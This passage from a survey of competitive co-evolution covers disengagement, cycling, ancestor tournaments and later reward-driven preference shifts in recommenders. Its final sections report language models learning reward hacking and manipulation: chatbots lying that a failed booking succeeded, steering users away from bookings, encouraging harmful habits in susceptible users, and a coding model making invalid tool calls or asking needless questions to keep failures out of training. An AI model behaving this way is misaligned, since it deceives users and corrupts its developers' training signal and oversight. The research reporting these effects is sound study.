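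Ficici proved that the Nash rule is monotonic, and Miconi reports that Pareto dominance is also monotonic under certain conditions. But this is guaranteed only if the search keeps all past opponents and tests new candidates against them. Nash solutions are also usually mixtures of strategies, which are awkward to store and evolve. Pareto dominance often eliminates too few candidates, and in some experiments by Ficici and Jordan Pollack, more than 75% of those explored were undominated. Miconi therefore expects many researchers to keep using the average score despite its theoretical defect.

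### A game in which the true ability is visible

In most competitive problems, no one can see an agent's true ability and compare it with its score. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed three simple games that make this comparison possible. In the usual form of the simplest game, each player is a string of 100 bits, its ability is the number of 1s, and the player with more 1s wins. An observer can count the 1s, but selection depends only on match results.

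Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes runs with two populations of 25 players each. When every player met 15 opponents from the other population, both populations climbed to the maximum. When each player met only one opponent, one population sometimes won all its matches. The winners then all had the same score, as did the losers, so selection had no differences to act on within either population. This failure is called disengagement.

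Disengagement is more likely when one side has the easier job. For example, producing a list that needs sorting is easier than producing a program that sorts it. Cartlidge imitated such an advantage through mutation. When a bit mutated in one population, the "parasites", it became a 1 with a probability of 75%, compared with 50% in the other, the "hosts". Without selection, mutation pulls the parasites towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50. In a typical run, both populations came close to 100 ones before they disengaged. They then drifted back towards those levels, so the parasites were getting worse even though they won every match.

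A population can also improve without its score changing. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) shows a run with a larger difference in bias, in which both populations had about 50 ones when they disengaged around generation 150. The parasites then drifted up to 75 ones and the hosts down to 25, while the parasites' score stayed at 100% and the hosts' at 0%.

### Specialists, cycles and comfortable draws

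Watson and Pollack's other games give each player several abilities. In one version with ten, the players compare the ability on which they differ most, and whoever is higher on it wins. A player with 80 on one ability and 40 on the other nine beats a player with 50 on all ten, because the gap of 30 is larger than the gaps of 10, even though the winner's abilities total 440 and the loser's total 500. According to Noble, populations in this game concentrate on a few abilities at a time and never produce true generalists, a pattern known as over-specialisation.

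If players instead compare the ability on which they are most similar, the game becomes intransitive. Suppose three players have two abilities each. A has 20 and 70, B has 50 and 60, and C has 30 and 50. A beats B by 70 to 60 and B beats C by 60 to 50, both on the second ability, but C beats A by 30 to 20 on the first. If A replaces B, and C then replaces A, each newcomer has beaten its predecessor, yet the sum of the current player's abilities has fallen from 110 to 90 to 80. B can then beat C, and the cycle begins again.

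Noble reports that true ability fell in Watson and Pollack's runs of this game, and attributes the fall to selection rather than random drift. Disengagement removes the pressure to improve, whereas here selection lowers ability. Testing more players does not necessarily help. Pablo Funes and Enrique Pujals analysed two-dimensional games of this sort mathematically and found that, depending on the game, a simple search either progresses at a steady average speed or wanders at random. In the games where it wandered, larger populations made no qualitative difference, but separating the teachers from the learners did.

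Two populations can also settle into a mediocre stable state in which neither is under pressure to improve. Cartlidge gives the example of two chess populations whose members deliberately lose every game they play as black. Each side wins half its games, just as it would if both played brilliantly. In 2004 Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically for this problem.

Observers can easily miss such failures if they follow only the best player of each generation. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack instead average the results of whole populations and compare the newest population with the oldest in memory. In their experiments with numbers games and rock-paper-scissors, this method distinguished steady progress from disengagement and cycling.

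### Keeping opponents within reach

The best-developed remedies address disengagement. Cartlidge's own, reduced virulence, takes its name from natural parasites, which may do better if they don't kill their hosts. It stops rewarding the stronger population for winning everything. If x is the share of matches that a parasite wins, its reward is

f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²

where v, the virulence, lies between 0.5 and 1. The reward peaks when x equals v. With v = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters of its matches gets the full reward of 1, and one that wins them all gets 0.89, the same as one that wins half. Parasites that some hosts can beat therefore leave more offspring, and their matches still reveal which hosts are better.

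Cartlidge tested this on parasites with a mutation bias of 90%. With ordinary rewards, the populations typically disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. When v was 0.75 from the start, they stayed engaged throughout, but switching to 0.75 after they had disengaged made no difference.

Easier opponents also reduce progress. Cartlidge measured this by having a single population play against itself, which prevents disengagement in this game. After 600 generations, the players averaged 99.1% of the maximum with ordinary rewards, 94.8% with v = 0.75, and 75.1% with v = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest virulence at which the populations stay engaged, which is hard to know in advance.

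Later methods adjust themselves during the run. Autonomous virulence adaptation changes v according to the population's average score. Substitution of the fittest acts when the gap between the two populations' average scores widens. It replaces the best players in the leading population with copies of its worst, and the worst players in the trailing population with copies of its best. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being*, compared these methods with reduced virulence on 55 combinations of mutation bias, with 100 runs of each.

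| Method | Combinations in which all 100 runs stayed engaged | Combinations in which hosts reached the maximum in all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced virulence | 11 | 18 |
| Autonomous virulence adaptation | 22 | 16 |
| Substitution of the fittest | 35 | 17 |

The methods differ greatly in how well they maintain engagement, but they produce the best hosts almost equally often, partly because some populations disengaged only after the hosts had reached the maximum. None of the methods reliably helped hosts whose mutations strongly favoured 0s. Engagement is only a condition for further selection, so it is a poor measure of ability.

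A test on a more practical problem supports the same conclusion. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge evolved recommendations for meals and exercise, which they could also score against nutritional guidelines and a user's preferences. Adaptive virulence kept the populations engaged more reliably, but substitution of the fittest found better recommendations. Substitution reached an acceptable standard with populations of 130, while the other methods needed 260.

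Miconi and Channon, in *Strikes-Out Algorithm*, avoid the problem by comparing how two members of the same population score against a common opponent. The one with the better score wins the comparison, even if both lose to the opponent. If the numbers game recorded margins, a host with 45 ones would lose to a parasite with 80 by a smaller margin than a host with 40, so selection could still favour the host with 45. The method needs these margins, so it doesn't help when the only result is a win or a loss.

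## Evolving populations tested against their ancestors

In the numbers game, an observer can count the 1s. Most contests have no such outside measure, but a computer can store every agent from a run. Researchers can then match agents against opponents from any generation, including ones they never met during the run. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller applied this kind of test to simulated pursuit and evasion in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995).

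A population of pursuers evolved alongside a population of evaders, with neural networks controlling the animals' movements. Selection depended on how well each animal did against the other population's last champion. Scores from such a run are ambiguous. If the evaders' scores fall, the evaders may have got worse, or the pursuers may have improved faster.

Matches between opponents from different generations can separate the two explanations. If one evader escapes old pursuers more easily than new ones, the pursuers have improved, at least against that evader. If one pursuer catches old evaders more easily than new ones, the evaders have improved too.

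### Building and reading the table

Cliff and Miller arranged matches against ancestors in a table called CIAO, for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". After the run, the best pursuer of each generation plays the best evader of its own generation and of every earlier one. Each result fills one cell, and together they fill only a triangular half of the table because no pursuer plays evaders from later generations. A second triangle shows the results for the best evaders against current and earlier pursuers.

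Here is a small invented example, with the number of evaders caught in 100 chases:

| Pursuer from generation | Evader from 100 | Evader from 200 | Evader from 300 | Evader from 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | | | |
| 200 | 65 | 50 | | |
| 300 | 80 | 65 | 50 | |
| 400 | 60 | 80 | 65 | 50 |

The diagonal holds the scores from the run itself, which stay at 50 throughout. The evader is the same all the way down a column, so any change comes from the pursuers. In the first column they improve from 50 to 80, then drop to 60. The last champion has lost some of its predecessor's ability against early evaders, but its current score is still 50, so the run's own scores don't reveal the loss. Each row keeps the pursuer fixed and shows how the evaders have changed.

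When both sides progress steadily, a champion's results improve smoothly as its opponents come from earlier generations. Regular cycling instead produces diagonal bands in the grid of results. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, for example, the result depends only on how many generations separate the two players, and all cells with the same separation lie on one diagonal. A champion might beat opponents from 10 generations ago, lose to those from 25 and beat those from 50.

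Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, produced such bands by evolving two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one per move, and the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations. Even in this simple game, the bands became clear only after image processing removed small details.

Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published tables in the literature, none with regular bands. Eight showed smooth progress, 4 showed no progress, and 10 were an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. A patch appears when both champions keep the same strategy for a while and then change at irregular intervals. Some researchers had read the patchwork as evidence of cycling, but Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can also produce it. They recommend looking at what the agents do, for instance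 by marking each generation in which one side's champion mostly plays paper and the other's mostly plays rock. A repeating sequence of these marks is much better evidence of a cycle than the patchwork is.

Filling in the table can also require more contests than the run itself. With P individuals in each population and G generations, the run in Cliff and Miller's design needs 2 × P × G contests, while the two triangles need about G² if each pairing takes one contest. The table therefore requires more contests once G exceeds 2P. For example, with 100 individuals on each side and 700 generations, the run would take 140,000 contests and the table about 490,000.

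### Other ways to compare generations

Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's master tournament matches each generation's champion with the opposing champions of every generation, including later ones. It takes no more contests than Cliff and Miller's two triangles, which form the same square when joined along the diagonal. But reading the whole square shows how a champion performs against later opponents that it never met. Improvement against them is some evidence of global progress, though they descend from opponents that the champion's own population helped to shape.

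To save time, Miconi and Channon sample about every tenth generation. A run of 500 generations then gives a 50-by-50 table, which takes a hundredth as many contests as testing every generation. Sampling hides brief reversals but preserves long-term trends, which are usually easier to see without the details.

The dominance tournament needs even fewer games because it keeps only a short list of champions. The first generation's champion opens the list, and a later champion joins if it beats everyone already on it. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed the method for simulated robot duels, in which they used 288 games to decide which of two robots was better. At that rate, a full table for 500 generations would take 72 million games. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004), Stanley and Miikkulainen explain that the list should show whether evolution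 is producing a series of strictly stronger strategies or only switching between alternatives.

For example, if champions cycle through rock, paper and scissors, with rock first, paper joins the list because it beats rock. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it stays off, and the list remains at two names however long the cycle continues. The list leaves out detail, so a champion that beats everyone on it may still lose to an earlier champion that never joined. Miconi and Channon doubt that so short a list captures the course of a whole run.

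All these methods track only champions, and Bader-Natal and Pollack point out that the results can depend on how the "best" individual is defined. Their own method compares whole populations, which takes many more contests. With 100 individuals on each side, each cell takes 10,000 contests, so a table for 700 generations would take 4.9 billion. Sampling every tenth generation reduces this to 49 million.

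### Training against past champions

Old opponents can expose forgetting, so they can also be used in selection. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame" that keeps the best individual of every generation to test later ones. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) compared this method with ordinary co-evolution and got different results in each of two settings.

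The experimenters simulated small wheeled robots in a square arena. The predator had a camera, while the prey was twice as fast but could detect objects only within three or four centimetres. They evolved populations of 100 for 100 generations and repeated each set-up ten times. Under ordinary co-evolution, each robot faced the champions of the ten previous generations. On average, performance in the master tournament did not rise.

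The robots' behaviour explains why. Some predators chased the prey, and others waited for it to come near. Some prey kept still by a wall, and others moved fast around the arena. Chasing beats keeping still, moving fast beats chasing, waiting beats moving fast, and keeping still beats waiting. In the best run, the prey adopted the fast strategy at generation 21, abandoned it after 15 generations, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98.

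Nolfi and Floreano then used a "hall of fame", drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations. The strategies became more stable, and performance in the master tournament rose to near its maximum. In direct matches, the hall-of-fame robots also tended to beat those from ordinary runs, but by a smaller margin than the difference in tournament results would suggest.

In the second setting, where the prey also had a camera, ordinary co-evolution produced steady progress without a hall of fame. The hall of fame still gave the larger rise in the master tournament, but its robots tended to lose direct matches against the ordinary ones. Results varied a lot between runs, and one comparison favoured the hall of fame, in that its predators caught ordinary prey more often than they caught hall-of-fame prey. The evidence against the hall of fame is therefore weaker than some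 later summaries imply.

The tournament and the direct matches can differ because a master tournament tests hall-of-fame robots on much the same opponents that selection used, so a good score may not carry over to other opponents. As the archive grows, robots also meet new champions less often. By generation 100, the newest champion has only about a one-in-ten chance of being among the ten opponents a robot meets.

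### Opponents from separate runs

Miconi and Channon's own results help explain their remedy, which is to hold matches between agents from different runs. They evolved creatures made of jointed blocks that competed in pairs to end up closer to a cube. Each creature faced the opposing population's current champion. In one run, the eleventh champion in their sample beat all 50 sampled opponents, including those that evolved later. Selection nevertheless replaced it with a creature that got even closer to the cube against the opposing champion of the time. The opposing population then took the lead by evolving creatures that beat this specialist, although the discarded champion would have beaten them.

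Miconi and Channon next took two runs, with two populations each, and matched every sampled champion against the 150 champions from the other three populations. The thirty-fourth and thirty-sixth champions of one population beat nearly all of them. Four others from the same population, including the discarded eleventh, scored much lower. All six had beaten every opponent in their own run, so that record was not enough to tell the best creatures from the merely good ones.

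Home records could even reverse a comparison between the two runs. One population from the second run contained several champions with perfect home records, while one from the first run contained none because its champions had faced harder opponents at home. Yet after the tenth sample, the champions from the first run did much better against the wider set.

Even opponents from separate runs don't represent all possible opponents, because the runs share the same bodies, rules and search method and may miss the same strategies.

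### Filtering out gains that do not generalize

The case of the discarded champion is a reason to check each new agent against other opponents before it replaces an old one. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, built such a check into selection. They kept 80 predators and 80 prey. In each phase, 10 members of one population evolved against 10 varied opponents for 100 generations. Then all 80 original members and the 10 evolved ones faced the full opposing population, and the best 80 survived. A robot that had improved against its 10 training opponents but got worse against the other 70 would probably not survive this selection.

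They ran this method five times, for 150,000 generations each. The predators' scores against current prey declined over the run. At the end, they scored about 0.25 against current prey and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey scored about 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000.

Simione and Nolfi describe this as historical progress by the robots that scored higher against old opponents. But each comparison keeps the robot fixed and varies its opponent, so strictly it measures the opponent's improvement. Their other test keeps the opponent fixed. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against final-generation prey than predators from generation 30,000 did. Prey from generation 120,000 likewise did significantly better against final-generation predators than prey from generation 70,000 did. The timing is approximate, because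 there were only five runs and many separate significance tests, but the general direction is clear.

In a control experiment, all 80 robots evolved against all 80 current opponents without the filter. By Simione and Nolfi's measures, this produced neither historical nor global progress, so facing many current opponents was not enough to produce either. In matches between experiments, the final robots from the filtered runs also outperformed those from the control.

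In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared the filter with three methods that keep archives. They ran each method ten times on a similar predator-and-prey task, with 75 billion simulation steps per run. They divided each run into ten phases and measured how far back the final robots' results kept improving against opponents from earlier and earlier phases.

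| Method | Source of opponents | Phases of steady improvement, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | All past champions | 4 |
| Maxsolve* | A limited archive that favours strong opponents | 4 |
| Archive* | One archive shared by ten populations | 3 for predators, 5 for prey |
| Generalist | Current opponents, with the filter | 10 |

All four methods made global progress in the long term, so training against past champions can work, although the results with two-camera robots might suggest otherwise. The archive methods also had periods of decline, which the filtered method avoided on average. In matches between champions from different methods, the filtered method's robots were significantly better than those from each of the other methods. Sharing an archive among ten populations also produced better robots than the simple archive, probably because the shared archive contained more varied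 opponents.

Nolfi helped develop the winning method, and the comparison covers only one task. It also has no ordinary run without an archive or filter, so we can't tell how much the simple archive helped. Even the best robots had specific weaknesses. Two of the filtered predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other methods, but another generally good filtered predator began to spin harmlessly in place when a prey robot moved back and forth in a certain way.

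### Language models and battling programs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The programs share a memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction at a time. Any program can overwrite any cell, so it can plant an instruction that stops an opponent that executes it. The last program still running wins.

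A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the first programs and then proposed changes to them. A search procedure tested the changed versions in battle and kept the best programs of several different types. The model never changed, so any progress was in the programs.

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the resulting specialists could beat or draw with 96.3% of the human programs, but on average a single specialist could do so against only 27.9%. The first figure is a poor guide to how any one program would fare, because a collection can succeed against almost every opponent even when each member succeeds against only a minority of them.

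In the main experiment, each round searched for a program that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran it from 96 different starting programs and varied how many past champions each round included. They then tested the new champions on 317 human-written programs whose results played no part in selection. On average, champions from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of these programs, even when each round used only the latest champion as its opponent. One of the better programs beat 80% of the human-written programs and drew with another 4%.

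Longer histories made cycles rarer. Kumar and colleagues counted every set of three champions that beat one another in a circle, and found 77% fewer with a history of ten champions than with a history of one. Opponents from the immediate past can therefore be enough to produce some general improvement, but many cycles can remain.

This is stronger evidence of global progress than a master tournament would give, because the human programs come from outside the evolving system. The model's prior knowledge of those programs probably explains little of the result, since programs it wrote without any search beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. It is less clear how much the changing opponents contributed, because each round started from all the earlier champions, so later programs also had more search behind them. Separating the two effects would require an equally long search against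 fixed opponents.

Champions from independent runs also became slightly more alike in which human programs they beat, but not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend is weak and appears only in averages over many runs. Within a single run, the champions' behaviour also changed less and less, partly because the method makes each new champion a smaller share of the opponents.

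### Bacteria, water fleas and stored parasites

Biologists can do similar tests with organisms that survive storage. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008) discuss two such experiments in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*. In one, reported in 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* evolve in the laboratory alongside a phage, a virus that infects it. They moved the two to fresh growth medium at intervals and froze samples along the way. Later they exposed bacteria from one date to phages from another.

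Phages from two transfers earlier (about 14 bacterial generations) infected the bacteria less well than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected them better. The same pattern held for samples up to 30 transfers apart, or roughly 210 generations. We would expect this pattern from an arms race, in which both sides keep accumulating useful mutations.

Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) found a different pattern in a pond. Water fleas and their bacterial parasites leave dormant stages in the sediment, whose layers covered about 30 years. The researchers revived both and tested parasites on water fleas from earlier, contemporary and later layers. The parasites infected contemporary water fleas better than earlier or later ones. In an arms race, they should have infected the earlier ones even better.

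Gandon and colleagues explain the pond results by fluctuating selection. When one type of host is common, parasites that can infect it spread. That type then becomes rarer and another takes its place, so the frequencies of the types rise and fall without lasting improvement on either side. In their simplest model, there are two types of host and two types of parasite, and the parasites follow the hosts with a delay. Their average success at infecting hosts is

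W(D) = 1/2 + a × b × cos(C − 2πD/T)

Here D is the time shift, positive if the parasites come from a later date than the hosts. T is the length of a cycle, a and b are the sizes of the swings in the two populations, and C is the parasites' delay as an angle. This version assumes that each sample comes from a single moment.

Suppose the cycle lasts 20 years, the parasites are 2.5 years behind (C = π/4), and both swings are 0.3.

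| Date of the parasites relative to the hosts | Average infection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 years earlier | 43.6% |
| 2 years earlier | 51.4% |
| Same date | 56.4% |
| 2 years later | 58.9% |
| 10 years later | 43.6% |
| 20 years later | 56.4% |

A researcher who tested only samples two years apart would see infection rise from 51.4% to 58.9%, as in an arms race. Samples ten years apart give the pattern seen in the pond, with contemporary parasites doing best. Samples 20 years apart give the same result as contemporaries, which could wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. Researchers therefore need to test a range of intervals, including long ones, to tell the two processes apart. Short intervals are uninformative for simulated agents too, because selection almost guarantees that a champion does well against the opponents just used to select it.

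In the model, the pond pattern can appear only if the time between samples is more than C/π and less than 1 − C/π of a cycle, which in the example means between 5 and 15 years. This is possible only if the parasites are less than a quarter of a cycle behind. Gandon and colleagues infer that the pond's parasites were adapting more readily than their hosts, perhaps because they had shorter generations or more genetic variation. Each layer of sediment mixes material from several years, so real cycles may be hard to detect. In the model, layers that span half a cycle reduce the swings in infection to about 40% of their true size.

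A similar pattern can arise within one person. Gandon and colleagues describe a patient with chronic hepatitis C. In 1990, the patient's blood contained no antibodies that could neutralize either that year's strain of the virus or the strain from 1977. A year later, the blood could neutralize the 1990 strain but still not the 1977 strain.

The two processes can also occur together, with some genes in an arms race while others fluctuate, or one can follow the other. Early mutations may help against nearly all opponents, but once these have spread, further gains may involve trade-offs that lead to cycles. An experiment that stopped during the first stage would make long-run progress look greater than it is.

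### Breeding an opponent for the champion

The opponents in the record do not react to the agent under test, however long the record is. Nolfi and Floreano also ran a more demanding test, in which they held the best robots from their co-evolution experiments fixed and evolved a new population from scratch against each one.

In most settings, the new population soon found a nearly perfect counter-strategy, even against champions from runs in which the master tournament had shown clear progress. These counter-strategies were often simple and would have failed against other opponents. A champion can therefore have improved against a wide range of opponents and still be highly exploitable by one evolved specifically against it.

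The exception came from robots that sensed each other's lights in an arena with 13 obstacles. In 8 of 10 attempts, the new predators caught the champion prey less than 15% of the time. Predators that had co-evolved with such prey caught them at least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 runs. The new predators' low catch rate does not prove that the prey were hard to exploit, because the first new predators almost never caught anything, which left selection with almost no successes to build on. The co-evolved predators had started with easier prey. New prey could still learn to escape the champion predators.

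Nolfi and Floreano suggest that some contests may have no strategy that works against every opponent. If so, a population that keeps switching strategies may be doing as well as it can, and an improvement would be the ability to recognize an opponent and change strategy within a single match.

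## Experiments on whether learners make their own tasks easier

So far, the tasks have changed mostly because an opponent was adapting too. A learner can also change its later tasks through its own actions, without an opponent. Krueger and colleagues studied when learning algorithms come to exploit this, using simulated worlds small enough that one can see exactly what the learner could gain.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

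An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

The news recommender from the first section, for example, has an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers. If training rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, this incentive may stay hidden, because the benefit comes later. A developer who keeps the most accurate of several recommenders could accidentally reveal the incentive, since those that happened to lose their hard-to-predict readers will look more accurate. Even so, the recommender may not act on it, perhaps because it can't learn which stories drive people away.

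A learner that leaves its tasks alone may just be too weak to change them. To rule this out, Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", a programming term for small checks of a single function. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Giving up reward now for easier tasks later

In the first test, the learner predicts two numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. The second number is always random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first is normally random too, with mean 0 and variance σ², but it is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. Predicting 0 for both numbers minimizes the expected loss at the current step. However, predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number makes the next step easier. This adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and reduces it by σ² at the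 next step, so it lowers the long-run loss if σ² is larger than 0.25.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point at the current step and loses a full point at the next. A player who always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for always cooperating. Training counts only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it is giving up reward now for a better position later.

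Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning the settings of learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the learners' settings. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but the learners now often failed, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

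This happened even when copying took place after every step, so that selection depended only on each learner's latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because a learner's successive actions are correlated. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, which would make its latest reward 0, compared with −0.5 for a habitual defector. When they replaced the copying with an outer procedure that maximized total reward over an interval, learners also cooperated, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

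Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, can fail without any outer procedure. The learner does not see its previous move, so its estimates average over both rows of the table. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets the −0.5 for defecting twice or the 0 for cooperating twice, which can make cooperating look as good as defecting. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. These five belonged to a set of 30 runs, of which only 10 failed. All 30 had a start that favoured cooperation, including an artificial memory of losing half a point by defecting. Without such a start, the learner always ended up defecting.

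### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the better position. If the next learner defects, it gets +0.5, while the cooperator gets at most 0. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, cooperating becomes a disadvantage.

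In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with copying after every step, where the rate of cooperation still reached 20%. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues next simulated something closer to a real product, a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will choose, and the site puts one type of article at the top. The more a type of reader likes the top article, the more often those readers come back. Seeing the article also increases their interest in similar articles. Every recommender in this simulation therefore changes its audience, and the experiment tests whether population-based training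 makes the change larger.

Each of the 20 trials had 20 recommenders. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but the mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader remained.

Faster learning could explain part of this, because a recommender that knows what readers like will show them articles that bring them back. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared audience changes at the same level of accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training changed their audiences less than the others did below about 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. Scoring the recommenders on the original readers as well would separate what they learned about readers from the effect of changing the audience.

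The results held only when the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than the readers' interests did.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in the audience. In the unit tests, the copies of the environment always follow the same rules, so a learner can move between them without relearning anything. But copies of the news site soon have different readers with different interests, and a recommendation that works on one may fail on another. The main effect of swapping was to slow learning when there was no population-based training.

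### Changing what users want

Ideally, a developer would know how a recommender will change its users' preferences before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of what users saw and chose, then used it to simulate how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. Because people's preferences also change for good reasons, the method compares the simulated preferences with the users' initial preferences and with those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

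The method then estimates how much users would have valued the items they chose under each set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. One recommender maximized immediate engagement and another maximized long-term engagement. A third also planned for the long term, but it was trained to give equal weight to engagement and to the two comparison scores, which penalized it for changing users' preferences.

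| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but the value of its items was slightly negative when judged by users' initial preferences. A company that tracked only engagement would have picked it. Training a recommender for immediate engagement instead reduced the change in users' preferences but did not prevent it.

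No company can observe its users' true preferences, so it would have to rely on the learned model. For the long-term recommender, the model estimated the total of the three scores in the table at 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. It therefore underestimated the problem but still scored the penalized recommender much higher, at 14.87.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up that rewards changing users' preferences. Their simulated users choose more predictably when they have certain preferences, which allows higher engagement. Krueger and colleagues also built the incentives into their experiments deliberately. Such experiments can show that a training method leads a learner to act on an incentive when there is one, and a single clear case refutes the idea that rewarding only immediate results always prevents this. They can't show how often this happens in real products,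 where the incentive may be weak or learning to do the task may be the easier way to improve. Context swapping worked in both unit tests and then failed in the recommender, so passing a simple test is only limited reassurance.

### Language models trained on simulated users

Language models allow richer experiments, because a second model can play the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user asks for help with a booking, but the tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

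The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This is a clear case of steering, because the chatbot could not make the booking and got better ratings by changing what the user wanted.

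In another scenario, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use, and only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. Standard tests for toxicity and for telling users what they want to hear did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated ratings are not representative of real users, but argue that a small minority of real people could plausibly respond this way. They also tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, which should make it easier for the chatbot to gain reward by influencing the user. The longer training did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps, perhaps because it was unstable.

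A learner cannot steer a fixed audience, but that does not make the audience's approval a good measure of quality. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users who stayed the same throughout. After training, one version of Meta's Llama model wrote sales pitches that the simulated customers preferred to the untrained model's in about 56% of comparisons. Human judges preferred them at a similar rate. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Other results were less consistent. In social media posts, the same training method nearly tripled the rate of disinformation for one model and reduced it by more than a quarter for another.

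### Language models trained on real users

Experiments with real users avoid the problem of unrealistic simulations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Llama to attract "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. It then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each trained with a different weight on Love reactions.

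| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so a chatbot can attract more hearts by saying goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. Random assignment shows that the training caused the increase in hearts, but each version received its hearts in conversations it had helped to shape. The 28% increase therefore doesn't measure how much users would have preferred the trained chatbot's replies in the same conversations.

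A model can also influence which of its attempts are used to train it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor originally discarded attempts with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

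Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases users still brought the same problems, but fewer of the hard ones affected the score. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because those users are trying to get work done. But the reward favoured asking questions, so the company needed other measures to notice the problem.

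### Users who choose their model

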